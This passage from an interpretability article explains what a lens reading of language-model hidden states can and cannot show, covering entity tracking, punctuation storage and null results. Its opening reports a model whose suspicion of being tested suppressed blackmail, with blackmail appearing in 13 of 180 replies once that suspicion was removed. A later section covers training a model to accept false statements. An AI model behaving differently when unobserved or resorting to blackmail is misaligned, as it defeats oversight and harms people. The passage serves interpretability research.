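The formula also shows that the rate depends on how many tokens are read, so it doesn't measure the model's degree of belief. If the grader wrongly flags one description in a thousand, reading 50 tokens flags about 5% of transcripts and reading 500 flags about 39%, even though the model is the same. A rate of 20% could mean that the model was certain in a fifth of the transcripts or slightly suspicious in all of them. The rates are useful for comparing conditions measured in the same way.

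Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such a suspicion affects behaviour, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a similar scenario. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" as the model read about the affair, and "threatening" and "murder" just before its reply. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 replies, so although these words resemble a plan for blackmail, they may only show that it understood the situation and the options.

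When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", the share of replies that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 replies. Its suspicion that it was being tested had therefore been one reason for its good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still refused in most cases and gave ethical reasons.

### Reactions during the user's message

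Developers first train a model on general text and then teach it to reply as an assistant, a stage called post-training. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after this stage. In one prompt, the user reports taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". These were prominent words in the J-lens at "is", before the user had finished the message:

| Dose | Before post-training | After post-training |
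|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg, a standard dose | pain, now, feels | safe, safely, maximum |
| 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose | pain, now, feels | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

Only the dose differs between the prompts, so it must be responsible for the change from "safe" to "unsafe". The researchers found a similar pattern in nine messages that mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. Both models expressed sympathy in their replies, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" reached the top of the J-lens during the user's message mainly in the post-trained model. In the earlier version, they tended not to reach the top until the reply. Nine prompts is a small sample, and the researchers chose which words to look for, but the earlier model is unlikely to have lacked the reaction, since it also replied with sympathy.

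One proposed explanation is that the post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's next word, which leaves the states on the user's tokens free for the assistant's thoughts. If post-training scores only the reply, any pressure to change those states must come from later tokens, as pre-caching requires. Circuit sharing could also explain the pattern. Post-training may teach the model to judge a dose when it starts to reply, and the same weights may then make that judgement earlier, whether or not the reply uses it. To test whether the reply depends on the early judgement, one could swap "dangerous" for "safe" in the hidden states at the user's tokens only, and check whether the reply still contains a warning.

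## Information that a per-token readout misses

In Claude before post-training, "grief" was mostly missing from the top of the J-lens readout during the user's message. The model may have had no such reaction while reading, or the J-lens may have missed it. Either could produce the same readout, so it helps to know how a readout can miss information that a model has.

### Content that the reader has no form for

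A lens can return only words, but a model may store some of the information it uses in a form that has little to do with words. The line-width experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used eleven passages and three tasks. The researchers counted the positions where a two-digit number or a number word reached the J-lens's top three.

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens |
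|---|---|
| Continue the passage, breaking lines at the same width | Almost none |
| Give the length of a line | A moderate number |
| Give the first letter of that length | The most |

Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, even the one whose readout contained almost no numbers. The answer in the last task is a letter, so the numbers in that readout weren't just the model's upcoming answer.

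The J-lens can show a character count. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to count silently as it read, the lens showed "forty" after a line of 40 characters, along with near misses such as 39, 41 and "fifty". But the count that controls line breaks probably lies along other directions. It only has to make a line break more likely at the right moment, which requires no link to the word "forty", so adding more number words to the search wouldn't find it.

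### Placing the question before or after the passage

The same effect appears with ordinary words. In the paired-question experiment, "adjective" was readable in a passage only after a question about the part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues got the same result for tense.

One prompt asked Claude when the events in a passage took place, and "past" appeared among the J-lens's top ten words. When the prompt asked only for the next word, "past" never appeared, yet Claude chose a past-tense word. Someone who read only the second run could have concluded that Claude hadn't registered the tense.

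A question placed after a passage can't affect the readout on the passage's tokens, so the readout shows what the model represents without being prompted by the question. To test whether a model represents a user as a child without being asked, a researcher should therefore leave the question out or put it last. Putting the question first tests whether the model can infer the user is a child while reading, when the task calls for it.

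A question placed before the passage can also put the concept into the readout. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can make it almost as readable as telling the model to concentrate on it. Even an instruction to ignore a concept raised its readability above a near-zero baseline. It's therefore safer to ask "What part of speech comes next?" than "Is the next word an adjective?" The researcher can also put the same question before a passage that calls for a verb. If "adjective" is just as prominent there, the question is producing it.

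When the question comes last in the prompt, the search has to include the question's tokens and the start of the reply, since the label may not appear any earlier. If the label first appears there, its position shows when the task made the model produce it, but the model may have used the property it names long before.

### Several entities at one token

A short list of words may not cover everything represented at a position. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 J-lens directions are active at a typical position in the middle layers, so a top-ten list omits more than half of them. It may omit fewer concepts than directions, since several directions can belong to one concept, but a concept at rank 15 isn't necessarily noise.

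One token's hidden state can also hold facts about several people in separate slots, which can mislead an ordinary probe. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied this in *Slot Machines*, using 10,000 prompts with four sentences about each of eight characters. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. They took Qwen3-32B's hidden states at the full stops, in layer 45 of 64, and tried to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

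An ordinary probe has one set of weights for each trait. Bogdan and Lindsey trained several sets, one for each slot, and a small router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets:

prediction(e, t) = softmax(Σ α(e, t, k) · W(k) · h(t)), summed over the slots k

Here h(t) is the hidden state, W(k) contains the weights of slot k, and α(e, t, k) is the share that the router for character e gives to that slot. The predictions were right 29.7% of the time with one slot, 47.0% with two, and 56.3% with four.

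These figures make sense given how many predictions there are of each kind. Each prompt has 32 full stops and 144 combinations of a full stop and a character described by that point. The character is the current one in 32 of these combinations and the previous one in 28. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed otherwise would score about 27%. If it also always got the previous character right, it would score about 46%. So a single slot finds little beyond the current character, although the previous character's trait is also present. The weights of the two main slots are almost uncorrelated (0.11), which explains why one set of weights can't work for both. The probes were worse at characters further back, except for the first one in the list.

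This can also lead to attributing a trait to the wrong person. If a text describes George as patient and then moves on to Mark, a readout that detects "patient" at a full stop in Mark's description may be picking up George's trait.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested what the model does with the copy of Alice's information at the tokens of Bob, the next character in a list. They patched Bob's tokens for three of the questions below, and for the question about opposite traits they steered the hidden state at Bob's trait.

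| Question | Effect of changing the copy of Alice's information at Bob's tokens |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | The answer shifts towards another character |
| Do neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | "Yes" becomes more likely if the new trait conflicts with Bob's |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character called? | Almost none |

The model uses the copy at Bob's tokens to relate neighbours to each other, but it uses Alice's own tokens to answer questions about Alice. If the researchers had tried only the last two questions, they would have mistaken the copy for another concept that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Asking the model about Alice is also a poor way to check a probe's reading at Bob's tokens, because the model's answer comes from Alice's tokens.

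Most of the tested models also struggled when one word applied to two people, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." On these sentences, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who did what with which item, while most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded even when the word was shared. It is unknown how they do this, so the slots found in Qwen may not describe what newer models store at one token.

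### Facts that the model has not combined yet

Many texts describe a situation that changes. For example, a text might say that the peach is in Box 1, then give instructions to put a watch into Box 1 and take the peach out. A model could update its record of the boxes after every sentence, or it could keep the facts separate and work out the contents of Box 1 only when asked. In the second case, no hidden state before the question contains the answer, so a readout that doesn't find it there is correct.

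Evidence that models assemble some information late comes from ordinary pretrained models. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B prompts that described seven boxes and ended in "Box 1 contains the", then trained linear probes on its hidden state at the final "the". Probes trained to identify which box held a given object were right less than 30% of the time for objects in the text, where chance is about 12%. Probes trained only to detect whether the object was in the box being asked about reached almost 90%, where chance is 50%. Probing at the full stop just before the question worked no better, and probes on the sentences describing changes to the boxes didn't recover their updated contents either.

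The earlier and final contents of the box were easiest to read at about the same depth, so the model didn't seem to work through the changes in order from layer to layer. If it had, the earlier contents should have been readable in lower layers than the final contents.

This argument depends partly on linear probes failing to find a record of all seven boxes, and such a record could exist in a form they miss. Tang and colleagues have better evidence from how the model handles removals. Probes could detect that an object had left a box at both the object's token and the box number, but erasing this information changed the answer only when it was erased at the object's token. The model therefore appears to mark the object as removed regardless of the box.

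This predicts that if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0, the model will mistakenly drop it from Box 3. CodeLlama-13B did so in 84% of such prompts and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. A model with an accurate record of each box would have no reason to make this mistake. Erasing the mark at the best layer brought the object back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about swaps in June 2026. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text swaps the items in R and S and asks what R contains. A model that updates its record would attach the sock to R immediately. On the researchers' account, the model leaves the original pairs alone and only stores a redirection:

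R → S, S → R, T → T

When the question is about R, the model follows the redirection to S and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentioned it.

Oh and Demberg patched hidden states between prompts in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. A patch at the full stop after the swap affected only the box that the prompt asked about. A patch at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for all the boxes. The result at the colon is weak evidence on its own, because a state so close to the answer may already contain it. The result at the full stop is more informative, because a complete updated record there should have carried over whichever box the question named.

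They also replaced the attention patterns of some of Gemma-9B's heads at the colon with patterns from a prompt whose answer was in a different place. This raised the logit of the object in that place in the original prompt by 6.8. When the other prompt had a different object there, that object's logit rose by only 0.3. These heads therefore seem to carry a location rather than the object. The prompts are artificial, with lettered boxes and one-token objects, though adding boxes and a second, irrelevant swap didn't change the result.

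Other models do update their record as they read. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to read a series of reshuffles and output the new order of the objects after each one. The models learned to combine neighbouring reshuffles in groups that double in size. In the idealised version, the hidden state at position t after layer l contains the combined effect of the last 2^l reshuffles. With eight reshuffles, the hidden state at the last position covers two after layer 1, four after layer 2 and all eight after layer 3. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders.

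Even here, a per-token readout can find nothing in the lower layers. After layer 2, the last position contains the combined effect of reshuffles five to eight, but not yet the order of the objects. A probe for the current order would succeed at the first four positions and fail at the other four, although the model had already computed much of what it needs to find that order.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) adds a causal test on models that reason in a few extra vectors instead of words before they answer. The researchers replaced these vectors with ones from a prompt that had a different intermediate result but the same last input. Replacing the vector at the marker that opens the reasoning made the model give the other prompt's answer in 90% of cases, compared with 72% at the second vector and 0.5% at the fifth. These models compute and use an intermediate result, but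 only the early positions affect the answer.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the models had different training. Li, Guo and Andreas's models had to output the order after every reshuffle, so they needed it at every position. Ordinary text rarely requires a full list of each box's contents after each sentence. Tang and colleagues add that their prompts name every object, so the model can always go back to the name. For a pretrained model reading a passage, the better default assumption is that it combines information late, and the question's tokens are the place to look for the combined result.

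A researcher can also cut the passage off after each sentence and ask the question there. Correct answers show that the model can combine the facts up to that point, but not that it had done so before being asked.

### Full stops, line breaks and scattered information

When a concept isn't readable at the word that expresses it, the model may have stored it at a token with little meaning, such as a full stop. Bogdan and Lindsey read the hidden states at full stops because traits were easier to find there than at random tokens. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes decoders that could largely rebuild the preceding sentence or list from the hidden state at its full stop. As with prompts rebuilt from final-layer states, this shows only that the information is recoverable.

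In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted articles, commas and other minor tokens from prompts, and scores fell on a test of general knowledge and a test of long texts. Scores fell even when they deleted only tokens that seemed irrelevant to the task. Part of the drop may come from the odd text that remains.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, 2025) set hidden states to zero instead of changing the text. They fine-tuned three models to answer questions such as "Is Harry round?" from a few facts and rules. In each layer, they tested whether the states at full stops and question marks were necessary (the model fails without them) and sufficient (it succeeds with only these states).

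| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | None |

The GPT-2 result is less surprising than it looks because the question mark comes at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so we would expect its hidden state in late layers to contain most of what the model needs. A better test of storage is to replace only the first full stop's hidden state with one from another prompt, then ask about that prompt's first sentence. In GPT-2 this worked best at layer 4, the layer where replacing the whole first sentence stopped working. In DeepSeek the success rate rose from about 20% to 60% at layer 4 and then fell, and in Gemma the replacement had little effect. Punctuation is therefore worth reading in any model, but finding no concept at a full stop is weaker evidence of its absence in Gemma than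 in GPT-2.

Models also differ in whether they rely on the hidden state at a line break. In Ma and Rui's rhyming experiment, only Gemma-3-27B did.

Information can also be spread over many tokens. According to Tang and colleagues, the contents of Box 1 are represented by the peach, the watch and a mark for removal, each at its own token, so no single state contains the list. To detect such cases, a researcher can patch a whole sentence and then each of its tokens separately. If patching the whole sentence changes the answer but patching any single token does not, the information is either spread out or present in several copies.

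### What a null result is worth

How much a blank readout shows depends on how often the reader would have found the concept if it had been there. Let s be that rate and f the rate of false hits when the concept is absent. Then

odds that the concept is present after a blank = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Suppose a concept is as likely to be present as absent, and the reader falsely reports it in 5% of the cases where it is absent. If the reader detects the concept in 90% of the cases where it is present, a blank (no report of the concept) lowers the probability that it is present from 50% to about 10%. If the detection rate is 30%, a blank lowers that probability only to 42%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate with positive controls, which are cases where they know the concept is present. Even if the reader succeeds on all of 20 controls, we can be 95% confident only that the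 rate is above 86%. The controls also have to match the test in model, layer and kind of token, since the detection rate can vary with each of these.

In a November 2026 study, Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to accept any statement in a special tag. In one test, they read the J-lens at the end of the tag, the first point where the model has processed the whole statement. For the score, they counted how many of the top ten words express falsity and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28.

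| Model | Statement in the tag | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents asserting one false statement | That statement | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents asserting one false statement | Other false statements | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept the tag | True | 0.010 |

The original model is a positive control for the word list, the layers and the position. The models trained on a single false statement are another, because they still reacted to other false statements, so training on such documents doesn't by itself stop the lens from detecting a reaction. Sutradhar and Roger also refitted the lens on each trained model, in case training had moved the relevant directions, but the scores for false and true statements in the tag still differed by at most 0.004.

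These checks support only the conclusion that the trained model doesn't produce the word-like signal of falsity that the original model produces at the same place. They don't show that the trained model believes the statement. The J-lens measures what a hidden state disposes the model to say, and the training consisted largely of documents that treat the tagged statement as true. The training could have removed the disposition to say "false" without removing other knowledge that the statement is false.

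The word list may also be too narrow, since its English part doesn't include "fictional", "pretend" or "hypothetical". A model that was only playing along might produce those words instead. Gurnee and colleagues found "fictional" in the J-lens when Claude played another character, so this is worth testing.

Sutradhar and Roger's comparison of statements inside and outside the tag is the closest thing to a positive control on the trained models. On a separate set of false statements, the original model scored 1.46 in the tag and 1.74 in a plain system prompt. The trained models scored at most 0.01 in the tag and 0.31 to 0.34 without it. The lens can therefore still detect falsity in the trained models, but the signal outside the tag is only about a fifth as strong as in the original model. Training may have made the models more likely to treat system prompts in general as true, or it may have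 weakened the signal without changing the models' underlying knowledge.

The model's behaviour also leaves room for doubt. When a user contradicted it twice, it still held to the false statement in 47% of conversations, or 55% after further training with rewards for not citing the tag. Some of the retreats in the other conversations may be mere compliance, which could be measured by applying the same pressure to true statements. After the further training, the model held less often to statements with higher falsity scores (a correlation of −0.37). Before it, the scores hardly predicted whether the model would hold to a statement (0.03), so they may have missed whatever made it give way.

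A stronger positive control would make the trained model represent a false statement as false while the tag is present. The researcher could, as in the paired-question experiment, put "Is the following statement accurate?" before the tag and read the same positions again. If words meaning "false" now appear, they were missing earlier only because the prompt didn't require that label. If they are still missing, the negative result is more convincing, provided that the same question raises the score for false statements outside the tag.

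A linear probe can serve as a control that doesn't depend on words. The researcher trains the probe on true and false statements outside the tag, confirms that it works there on the trained model, and then applies it inside the tag. If the probe separates true from false while the J-lens shows nothing, the model still has the distinction in a form that the lens doesn't detect. If the probe fails too, the researcher can add the probe's "false" direction to the hidden state inside the tag and check that both the probe and the lens respond. Otherwise, the tag might have changed the hidden states so much that neither works there.
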